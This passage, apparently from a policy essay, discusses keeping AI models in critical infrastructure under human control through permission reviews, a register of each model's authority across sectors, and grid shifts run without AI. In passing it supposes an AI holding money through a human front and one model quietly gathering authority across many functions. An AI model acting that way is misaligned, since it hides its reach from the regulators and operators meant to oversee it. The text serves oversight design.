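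The limits also need frequent review, because a software update can change an AI's abilities while its job stays the same. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment regularly and whenever the risks change. A rule that took as long to revise as the substation standard would go unchanged through several generations of AI models, so the grid operator would need authority to withdraw permissions itself.

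Reviewing each job separately would also fail to show how much authority one model had gained overall. The same model might forecast demand for a grid operator, screen payments for a bank and brief a minister, with reasonable limits in each place. A regulator could look for this buildup by requiring operators to register the models they use and what each may do, much as European financial firms register their technology contracts. The register would miss shadow AI and money that an AI holds through a human front, but it could show when many critical functions depend on the same model.

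Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before it becomes too difficult or expensive to reverse course. A grid operator could test whether it can still do so by occasionally running a shift without AI. If staff could no longer manage, the operator would have found a dependence that the formal permissions didn't show. Keeping people trained to take over costs money every year, including years when the AI works perfectly, so managers will be tempted to stop.
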